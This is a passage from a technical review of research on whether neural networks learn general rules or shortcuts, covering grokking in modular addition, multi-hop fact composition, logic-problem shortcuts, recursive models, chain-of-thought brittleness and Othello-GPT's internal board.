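For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. At k = 14, the number 100 lies 44/113 of a turn round the circle and 20 lies 54/113. These add up to 98/113, which is the position of 7. But 15 lies at 97/113, so it scores 0.998, almost as much as the 1 scored by the right answer. The other four frequencies separate the two. With equal weights, 7 scores a total of 5 across all five frequencies, while 15 scores only 1.4.

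To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts of the output scores that didn't come from the rule were slightly harmful.

This is much stronger evidence of a rule than a test score is, but the rule is narrow. The held-out sums come from the same table as the training sums, so they are in-distribution, and the network has no symbol for any number above 112.

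Other networks also solve the task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which simple networks without a transformer's attention mechanism used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while transformers used far fewer. In that work, changing the training settings could also produce a different circuit, or set of internal steps. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why particular frequencies emerge in two-layer networks by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies over others. The random seed also mattered for the BERT models of the previous section, where it selected between two shortcuts, but here the different frequencies all give correct sums.

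### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they used two measures to look for them in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss measures the network's error with only the five frequencies left in its output, so it falls as the rule improves. Excluded loss measures the error on the training data with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the rule.

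| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400: the rule forms | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The rule therefore formed over thousands of epochs while the training and test losses changed little. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the lag in test loss to the memorised answers, which act as noise that drowns out the rule on new sums. Performance improves only when training removes them. Someone watching only test accuracy would think the network had suddenly learned to add.

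### Why weight decay favours the rule

Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which at their settings shrank every weight by 0.1% per step. At that rate, a weight that receives no gradient from the loss halves in about 700 steps. Once the network has memorised the training sums, the gradient of the loss is nearly zero, and weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights.

A lookup table must store something for each of the roughly 3,800 training sums, while the circular rule uses the same five frequencies however many sums there are. The rule can therefore give equally confident answers with smaller weights. As it gets stronger, the loss depends less on the stored answers, and weight decay shrinks the weights that store them.

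In these experiments, the network did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so weight decay cannot be the only cause of grokking. They found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, and that adding noise to the updates also helped.

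Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking more generally by the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when they are within a middle range. A network that fits its training data with weights above this range generalises only after the weights shrink. Liu et al. used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. The long delay before generalisation is therefore a product of the training set-up, and networks can learn a rule without it.

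### Two facts in a row

Two-hop composition is closer to everyday reasoning. Given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a model should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using an artificial world with 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts, but used only 95% of them to build the two-hop training examples. The network had to answer without writing down the middle step.

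After 14,000 steps, the network got over 99% of the training examples right, but at most 9% of new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of these new combinations right. On combinations of the remaining 5% of facts, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps, although it had learned each of those facts individually.

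Grokking has the same explanation here as in arithmetic. There were 7.2 two-hop training examples for each single fact used to build them, so a lookup table would have to hold about 314,000 facts, while a network that chains facts needs at most 80,000, two copies of each single fact. When Wang and colleagues raised the ratio to 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before its training accuracy had levelled off. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not have this effect.

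The need for two copies also explains the failure. A transformer processes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, each with its own weights. Wang and colleagues replaced internal states with states from runs on other inputs and checked whether the answer changed, which let them trace the computation:

1. The layers up to the fifth look up "Barack" and "wife", and produce an internal representation of Michelle.
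2. The layers after the fifth combine this with "born" and look up 1964.

The network therefore needs Michelle's birth year stored in its upper layers. If "Michelle was born in 1964" appeared in training only as a standalone fact, nothing in training favoured storing a copy there. The lower layers hold the year, but the computation has already passed them when the network identifies the wife as Michelle.

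Comparison doesn't have this problem, because the network needs only one copy of each fact. To judge whether Barack is older than Michelle, it can look up both birth years at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in its upper ones. Wang and colleagues found that a network trained on comparisons did generalise to facts it had never seen in a comparison.

The network also succeeded on a harder version of the task, in which the training data left out some entities' values and gave only comparisons between those entities and others. It got 99.3% of new comparisons between the entities with missing values right, and had worked out most of those values without being trained to do so. The same kind of network, trained in the same way, learned one rule that works out-of-distribution and another that doesn't. The order of the layers explains this difference in this case, rather than a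 general tendency of gradient descent to memorise.

If this account is right, making the lower and upper layers share their weights should fix composition, since a fact stored in one place would then be available in both. Wang and colleagues tried this, and the network began to generalise to the remaining facts, though slowly. The account also implies that only an unfamiliar second hop should cause failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested each combination of familiar and unfamiliar hops on an ordinary transformer and on a looped one, which runs its input through the same four layers twice. A hop is familiar if its fact appeared in two-hop training examples. The figures are accuracies in percent.

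| First hop | Second hop | Ordinary transformer | Looped, artificial facts | Looped, facts in English from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Succeeds | 100 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | Improves late in training | 97 | 98 |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Fails | 97 | 79 |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Fails | 84 | 66 |

More varied training text has not solved the problem for ordinary transformers. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people appeared in two-hop statements, such as one about the birthday of someone's friend, while others appeared only in single facts. People in the second group had friends and enemies only within that group, so questions about this group belong in the last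 row of the table.

On this second group, the models got up to 97% of single-fact questions right, but only 1 or 2% of two-hop questions, under all nine training mixtures. On the first group, the best GPT-2 model got 76% of two-hop questions right when they were about people not covered in fine-tuning. Some of those answers may have been recalled, because pretraining had included two-hop statements about the same people. Three-hop accuracy was 1 or 2% for everyone.

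### Longer chains and written steps

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) asked which longer chains a transformer can learn from scratch. In their cycle task, the input lists the links between 2n points, which form either one ring or two equal rings. The network has to determine whether two marked points are connected. With six points, the choice is between a hexagon and two triangles. Any two links look the same in both cases, so the network must consider at least three together to get any information about the answer. In general, it must consider at least n links together.

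They call this number the globality degree. It is the size of the smallest set S of input positions for which

I(X[S], P; Y) ≥ 1/n^c for some constant c.

Here X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P for the count of each token in the whole input, and Y for the answer. The mutual information I measures how much X[S] and P together reveal about Y. The condition requires this information to be large enough for training to find in a reasonable time.

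Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the problem grows. They proved the "only if" part for a variant of the cycle task with one ring or three. The proof assumes random starting weights and gradients averaged over all inputs, much like the parity bound in the previous section. In their experiments, a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the original task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 steps.

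Transformers can overcome this barrier if the training data include written intermediate steps. Suppose one ring runs a, x, q and back to a, another runs n, y, t and back to n, and the question is whether a is connected to t. The written solution "a, x, q, a" follows the links from a and returns to it without reaching t, so the answer is no. Each step only requires finding the next link, which reduces the globality degree to 3, and transformers learned the task easily from such solutions. Giving the network space to write but training it only on the final answer doesn't help, according to a version of the same proof. That result doesn't directly cover reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, which can already write useful steps.

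A network can still learn the steps in a brittle way. In one experiment, a network trained on solutions that followed 6 links was perfect on the training distribution but failed a test that required 12. Abbe and colleagues fixed this with an "inductive scratchpad", in which the network writes each new step using only the question and the latest step, so every step is the same small task however long the chain becomes.

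With this change, the network generalised to the longer paths. Similar scratchpads extended parity from 30 bits in training to 50 or 55 in testing, and addition from 10 digits to 18, or from 4 to 26 with a less natural input format. These are real gains, but the researchers knew the rule and designed the steps around it. The networks also still worked only up to a certain length, while the rules apply at any length.

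### Evidence from large language models

Large language models see most of their training text about once, so they don't have thousands of epochs to replace memorised answers with a rule. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a text as memorised once its loss fell and stayed low. Performance on related benchmark questions improved later, at different times for different groups of texts. The lag was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

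This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiments provide. A model that predicts well in general can have a low loss on a text it hasn't memorised. Li and colleagues also grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, so each group's accuracy was bound to jump at that point. Their most interesting finding is that OLMoE's choices of experts, the subnetworks among which it distributes its work, became more similar from one text to another after the loss on the memorised texts had levelled off. This suggests more shared computation, but it doesn't show what rule, if any, the model learned.

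The two-hop results carry over better to pretrained language models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out the middle step, but they failed to combine two invented facts this way. This fits the circuit account if pretraining had already stored the real facts where a second hop could use them, though the experiment didn't examine the models' internals.

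A model can use shortcuts to answer questions about real facts. When asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might answer "United States" because the name and the country often appear together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts about 80% of the time when the middle item was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. If the models had learned a single general rule for chaining facts, their success should not depend so heavily on the type of fact.

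Newer models do better. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right without a chain of thought. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

Subramani later compared two OpenAI models on 24 new questions. One question started from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The models had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra was right every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When the models also had to identify the Danube from Einstein's birthplace, which added two more steps, Astra's score fell to 20%.

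Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suspects that looping helps, as one would expect from the small experiments. The comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in other ways and OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. Still, Astra's results show that earlier models' poor performance on long chains was not a fixed limit of gradient-descent training.

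Ordinary transformers can also get around this problem by writing out a chain of thought. Once a model has written "Michelle", the name is part of its input, and the next pass starts again from the lowest layers, so the model needs to store her birth year only once. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The length of task that models can handle without it has doubled about once a year, roughly half as fast as the length of software task they can handle with it. The failures on unfamiliar second hops therefore reflect the limits of a single pass, and are a poor guide to what a model can do when it writes out its steps.

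## Logic problems learned from examples: perfect test scores and hidden shortcuts

Deduction is a useful test of general reasoning because one procedure solves every problem, regardless of its subject or how it was chosen. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT could learn such a procedure from examples. Each of their SimpleLogic problems lists facts such as "Alice is happy" and rules such as "if happy and kind, then brave", and the network must decide whether another statement about Alice follows. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, with up to four rules per adjective and three conditions per rule, and the longest deductions take six steps. The meanings of the adjectives don't matter and the wording never varies, so the network needs no knowledge of the world.

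Forward chaining solves all these problems. It starts with the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions already hold, and repeats until nothing new appears. BERT is large enough to do this. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer does one round of chaining. A network with n layers then solves every problem of up to n − 2 steps, or ten steps for the standard 12-layer BERT.

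To see whether gradient descent would find such weights, they needed training problems. Drawing uniformly from all possible problems works badly, because over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

- Rule-first sampling picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, then picks the facts and rules at random and works out the answer by forward chaining.
- Label-first sampling decides which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks facts and rules that agree with that decision.

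Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method and trained a separate BERT model on each set. The table shows accuracy in percent by the number of steps needed to solve a problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
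| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

Each network did very well on new problems from its own sampler and much worse on problems from the other. Training on both kinds together didn't fix this. The network trained on the mixture got 95.6% of six-step problems right on that mixture, but only 55.2% on a slightly altered label-first set in which statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

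### Counting rules instead of applying them

A small version of the task shows how a network can score well without deducing anything. Suppose the only adjectives are happy, kind and brave, Alice is happy, and the question is whether she is brave. Six rules with a single condition are possible, such as "if happy, then kind". Given a few of these rules chosen at random, the answer is yes if they include "if happy, then brave", or both "if happy, then kind" and "if kind, then brave".

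| Number of rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selections for which the answer is yes | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

A network could answer yes whenever a problem has three or more rules, regardless of their content. If each number of rules is equally common, it would be right 82.5% of the time.

Problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer yes, because adding a rule can never undo a proof. In the rule-first data, the answer was yes for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The strength of this correlation depends on the sampler, so a network that relies on it will do worse when the sampler changes.

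Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used this clue by making a balanced version of the rule-first data, in which yes and no were equally common for every rule count up to 80. On this data, the original network's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A network trained on the balanced data got 68.1% of six-step label-first problems right, compared with 57.3% for the original network. So the number of rules accounts for part of the failure, but a large part remains.

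Other clues include the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and they are more informative together. Among rule-first problems with 15 facts, the answer was yes 90.8% of the time. Among those that also had 58 rules and a particular average rule length, it was yes 99.1% of the time. Removing every such clue is impractical, because balancing this last group means keeping only 18 problems in every 1,000, which takes at least 56 times as much data.

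Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, but the table suggests a less absolute conclusion. The rule-first network stayed at 96% or better on label-first problems of up to three steps, so it may have learned something close to chaining for short proofs and relied on clues for longer ones. They also stopped training after 20 passes through the data. Grokking can take far longer, so this experiment can't rule out a late switch to the proper rule.

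### Why the shortest rule that fits can be wrong

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, offer a theory of why near-perfect test scores and shortcuts go together. It rests on description length, the number of bits it takes to write down a rule in some fixed code. Write |f| for the description length of a rule f. The code has to satisfy

Σ 2^(−|f|) ≤ 1, with the sum running over all rules,

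which leaves room for at most 2^k rules of k bits or fewer. The theory studies an idealised learner that follows the principle of minimum description length (MDL). Among all the rules that fit its training data, this learner chooses the shortest.

In-distribution, the learner does well. If f* is the intended rule and there are n random training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

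(|f*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The proof is short:

1. A rule that is wrong on a fraction p of inputs fits all n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np).
2. If p is above (|f| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n, that probability is below δ · 2^(−|f|).
3. Adding this up over all rules gives at most δ, because of the condition on the code. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the data has an error rate within its own limit. The learner's choice is no longer than f*, so its limit is no higher than the one for f*.

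For example, if the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and there are 100,000 examples, the error rate is at most 0.7% with 99% probability.

This argument does not require the learner to find f*. Suppose the task is to recognise strings of one or more zeros followed by equally many ones, and the training data contain every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of these two strings can be shorter than a rule that counts, so the learner may choose the list, which wrongly rejects 000111. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only in-distribution inputs. Similarly, swapping a word's end letters probably takes fewer bits to describe than reversing the whole word.

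Gradient descent resembles this learner only loosely. Its bias toward simple solutions can also help, as in modular addition, where the correct circular rule was simpler than a table of stored answers. But in SimpleLogic, counting the rules is simpler than chaining them and fits most of the data.

### Hiding the text that a step does not need

Yang and colleagues propose to remove some shortcuts by limiting what the network can read. To work out add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, a model has to find that double(2) is 4, that the square of 4 is 16, or 6 modulo 10, and that 6 + 1 is 7. An ordinary chain of thought puts all of this into one growing text, and the network can read the whole text at every step. A recursive model opens a separate context for each subproblem:

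1. The main context holds the full expression and opens a new context for square(double(2)).
2. That context opens another for double(2), which returns 4 and closes.
3. The context for the square now holds a 4. It returns 6 and closes.
4. The main context adds 1 to 6 and gives the answer, 7.

The same network runs in every context, and only the answer passes back.

This restriction makes little difference when the test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. Yang and colleagues proved that a transformer reading the full text can reconstruct the current context with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. The description length therefore grows by little more than a constant factor, and so does the error bound.

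The restriction matters more out of distribution. Π(x) denotes the part of a text x that the recursive model receives. A network that receives only Π(x) must give the same answer wherever the same Π(x) appears, so if it solved a subproblem correctly in training, it will solve it inside any larger problem.

An ordinary chain-of-thought network has no such guarantee. Suppose the rule it learned is shorter than every rule that fits the training data by reading only Π(x). Then the network gets some training step right in its original context but wrong when given only Π(x). Otherwise, the learned rule would itself fit the data from Π(x) alone, but we assumed that every rule that does so is longer.

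Yang and colleagues used six-layer transformers with about 10 million parameters and expressions built from 21 functions. With enough data, both kinds of model became almost perfect on new expressions from the same generator. The researchers then trained both on expressions whose written working took up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Length of the working, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Ordinary chain of thought |
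|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

When the working was more than twice the training limit, the ordinary model was about as accurate as guessing a digit. When the test expressions were nested more deeply instead, its accuracy fell more gradually, while the recursive model stayed accurate. The recursive model's drop in the last row is partly due to individual contexts longer than any in training. It scored 85.0% without those cases.

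The length test alone doesn't show that shortcuts caused the collapse. These networks learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, and positions far beyond the limit never occurred in training. That could be enough to make the ordinary model fail.

A second experiment supports the shortcut explanation more directly. Yang and colleagues planted clues that always matched the answer in training, then broke the match in the test. Each clue was in the text available to the ordinary model but not to the recursive model. The last column shows how often the ordinary model gave the answer the clue pointed to.

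| Planted clue | Recursive model, % right | Ordinary model, % right | Ordinary model follows the clue, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned deep in the working | 87.3 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
| Hidden intermediate number | 86.0 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
| Combination of distant values | 95.7 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| Combination of values near the answer | 99.7 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Combination weighted by position | 97.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
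| Even or odd position of the answer | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

The ordinary model had scored at least 99.7% on all six when tested on the same distribution it was trained on. Like the image networks that relied on a small box, it used the clue even though it could have learned the task. Perfect clues are rare in ordinary text, so we can't infer from the experiment how often language models learn such shortcuts.

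Hiding context works as a remedy only if someone knows which text each step needs. Here, the training data marked where each subproblem began and ended. Hiding context also can't remove clues within the needed text. The number of rules in a SimpleLogic problem is one such clue, because the network has to read the rules to apply them.

### The "mirage" experiments

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University describe written reasoning in general as a "brittle mirage" that works on problems close to the training data and breaks down under moderate changes.

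They trained networks from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. "Shift" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so CARD becomes PNEQ. "Rotate" moves the first letter to the end, so CARD becomes ARDC. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the network writes the string after each one. The networks solved every test problem that used a pair of operations from training. The table shows the results for new pairs.

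| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step right, % | Answer right, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift–shift, shift–rotate, rotate–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
| Shift–rotate, rotate–shift, rotate–rotate | Shift–shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0 | 100 |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0 | 100 |

In the first row, the network rotates correctly and then seems to shift, as it always did after a rotation in training. It would turn CARD into ARDC and then NEQP, but the correct answer is RDCA. The rare successes fit this account because they came from strings such as ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, have this property.

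In the last two rows, the network still applies the operations in the order it learned. Shifting and rotating give the same result in either order, so it reaches the right answer through the wrong intermediate step. Mitchell similarly told Quanta Magazine that the steps large reasoning models write out don't necessarily reflect what goes on inside them.

Networks trained on four-letter strings also failed on every string of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to produce four. Networks trained on a range of lengths did better. The networks also failed on letters that had never appeared in training.

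Zhao and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question, and accuracy fell steadily as they changed more. This is weaker evidence of brittleness, because deleting or replacing a letter of the string can remove information the answer depends on.

These models were tiny and trained from scratch on very narrow data. Their size doesn't explain the results, though the narrow data might. In the revised paper, networks from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly, and so did two pretrained models after fine-tuning on the letter problems. On new combinations of operations, Llama 3 8B got 8.52% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both got every two-step problem right, but no one-step problems and almost no three-step ones.

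The point about narrow data still holds, and it matters more. In the first row of the table, a shift followed every rotation in training, so the data fit the rule "always shift after rotating". Zhao and colleagues also found that the networks recovered quickly when the missing combination made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. They take this as evidence that networks stay close to their training patterns. We would also expect this result if a network had already learned to rotate and needed only a few examples to learn when to do it.

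The recursion experiments support the second reading. Their ordinary chain-of-thought networks were also small, but they trained on many combinations of 21 functions rather than three combinations of two functions, and became almost perfect on new expressions of familiar length. The variety of training problems therefore seems to matter more here than the number of parameters.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the test loss is at most the training loss plus a term proportional to the difference between the training and test distributions. But an upper bound can't show that a network must fail. If the test problems never occur in training, the difference takes its largest possible value, and the bound is then consistent with any test loss, even for a network that has learned the right rule.

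The blogger Goedecke objects that whether AI reasoning is "real" is mainly a philosophical question, because there is no generally agreed definition of ideal reasoning. That is a fair criticism of the word "mirage", but we don't need such a definition to ask whether a network can apply a familiar operation in a new combination.

### When familiar steps combine safely

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, work out when it should be able to. In their setting, a model has seen every kind of step a task needs, but never the whole task. If the task has T steps of k tokens each, they prove that

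final loss ≤ (Bk / log 2) · (sum of the average losses on the T steps),

where B is the largest possible loss on one token. When the model's top choice for a token is wrong, it gave the right token a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least log 2. Averaged over the k tokens of the step, this is at least (log 2)/k. A low average loss therefore means that few steps go wrong, and the final answer can only be wrong if some step is. If each of 20 steps goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 2% of the time.

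The bound grows with the length of the chain, T, because errors can accumulate. The part due to limited data grows more slowly. With n examples of each kind of step, it is proportional to √(T/n) rather than T/√n, because one network learns from all nT examples.

This does not contradict the mirage experiments, because the theorem requires each step to be familiar in combination with everything the model reads when it takes that step. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the model read an instruction to rotate twice, which had never appeared in training. For such cases, Liang and colleagues add a term to the bound that measures the largest difference any network under consideration could have between its loss on the training steps and its loss on the steps in the new task. This term can be large if the network might have learned a shortcut.

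Their experiments on symbol sequences and school math problems support the optimistic side of the theory. Models trained on shorter chains of written steps could solve problems that needed longer chains, as long as they kept writing down the current state. On the symbol sequences, models trained without written steps did not learn how the operations combined.

### The same logic in another form

Rules can also change form while their logic stays the same. "If Carlos is good at soccer, Carlos joins the club" is logically equivalent to "Carlos is not good at soccer, or Carlos joins the club". In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 problems whose rules all had the "if … then" form. They tested it on 900 new problems in that form and on four equivalent versions. One version used "or", one added double negations, one used De Morgan's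 laws, which turn "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B", and one mixed all three changes.

Accuracies are in percent. The last column gives how often the model's answer to a mixed problem differed from its answer to the original.

| Training | "If … then" | "Or" | Double negation | De Morgan | Mixed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 68.3 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 19.0 |
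| Reinforcement learning | 70.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 37.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with LoGIST | 73.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 16.6 |

These drops of 5 to 10 points are much smaller than BERT's on SimpleLogic. The model had read a vast amount of text before fine-tuning, including sentences in all these forms. It also got almost a third of the original problems wrong, so some of the changed answers may be guesses that happened to differ. Finished models that Liu and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's o3, changed 21.1 to 37.5% of their answers.

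LoGIST, the method in the last row, converts each problem into a decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no choices that is identical for equivalent versions of a problem. A separate network turns the diagram into numbers and feeds them to the language model. This more than halved the share of changed answers after reinforcement learning, but the accuracy gap between the original and mixed problems shrank only from 7.5 to 6.2 points. Adding the diagram to the prompt as text helped little. With training on worked solutions, it raised accuracy on mixed problems by 0.4 points but also raised the share of changed answers from 19.0% to 21.3%.

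### Training on abstract logic, testing on ordinary language

Models can also carry logic from symbols to ordinary text. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on solutions that larger models had written to one of three kinds of abstract problem:

- Deduction: find values that make a logical formula true.
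- Induction: continue a sequence of numbers.
- Abduction: work backwards from a conclusion to the premises that would explain it.

They then tested the models on five sets of realistic problems in English, such as solving detective puzzles and checking claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. The largest gain was 14.6 points. On checking claims, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 72.0% to as much as 81.7%, while the larger Llama model that wrote its training solutions scored 77.1%.

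These are the best cases among many combinations of model, method and training data. Scores improved in 50 of the 64 combinations on a test of choosing the most likely explanation, and in 41 on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English. Training on deduction carried over best on average. It helped more with the detective puzzles than training on abduction did, even though those puzzles call for abduction. The quality of the solutions also mattered. When Qwen3-8B learned from the Llama teacher, which was the weaker of the two at the abstract problems, its scores on those problems fell in 43 of 48 cases.

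One FOLIO problem suggests what the training changed. Its premises imply that a cove in the South Shetland Islands is in Antarctica. The original Qwen3-8B disregarded those premises and relied on its prior assumption that the islands are only near Antarctica. After training on deduction, the model wrote that a premise might be false but that it had to accept it, then applied the rules. Accepting the premises is useful in any logic problem, and abstract exercises could teach this habit even if they didn't enable the model to make any new deductions.

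## Board games, taxi routes and orbits: whether prediction recovers the mechanism

A list of moves in a board game or a record of a planet's positions comes from a fixed process but, unlike a logic problem, doesn't include the rules. A network that predicts such sequences well may have learned the process, or only regularities that usually give the same predictions. Researchers have tested which is true in networks trained only on such sequences, and have looked for similar evidence inside general language models.

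### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move places a disc that traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. An arbitrary token stood for each of the 60 playable squares, and the network received no board, colours or rules.

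On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out of the training data every game that opened with one particular move, out of the four possible.

They then used probes to look for the state of the board in the network's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something about the world from that activity, here whether a square is empty, black or white, without changing the network itself. Two-layer probes got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer, while the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, got at least 20% wrong.

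The labels caused much of that last failure. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well if they label each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, rather than by colour. As *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains, a black disc belongs to the current player on odd moves and to the opponent on even ones. Weighted sums cannot convert one labelling into the other, because the match between colour and player reverses every turn.

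A high probe score can still be misleading, because much of the board is easy to predict from which squares the players have used. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour. A linear probe on Othello-GPT reached 99% accuracy, closing 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. This shows that the network's activity reflects which discs have been flipped as well as where discs have been placed.

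Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test for use, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe's output for one square changed, then repeated the adjustment in each later layer. They compared the network's top move predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and extra moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment.

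The edits worked as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. These boards are far outside the training distribution, so the result is strong evidence that the network computes legal moves from an internal board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later work as supporting a two-step procedure, in which the network updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all seven learned the board's layout.

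### Legal turns and impossible streets in Manhattan

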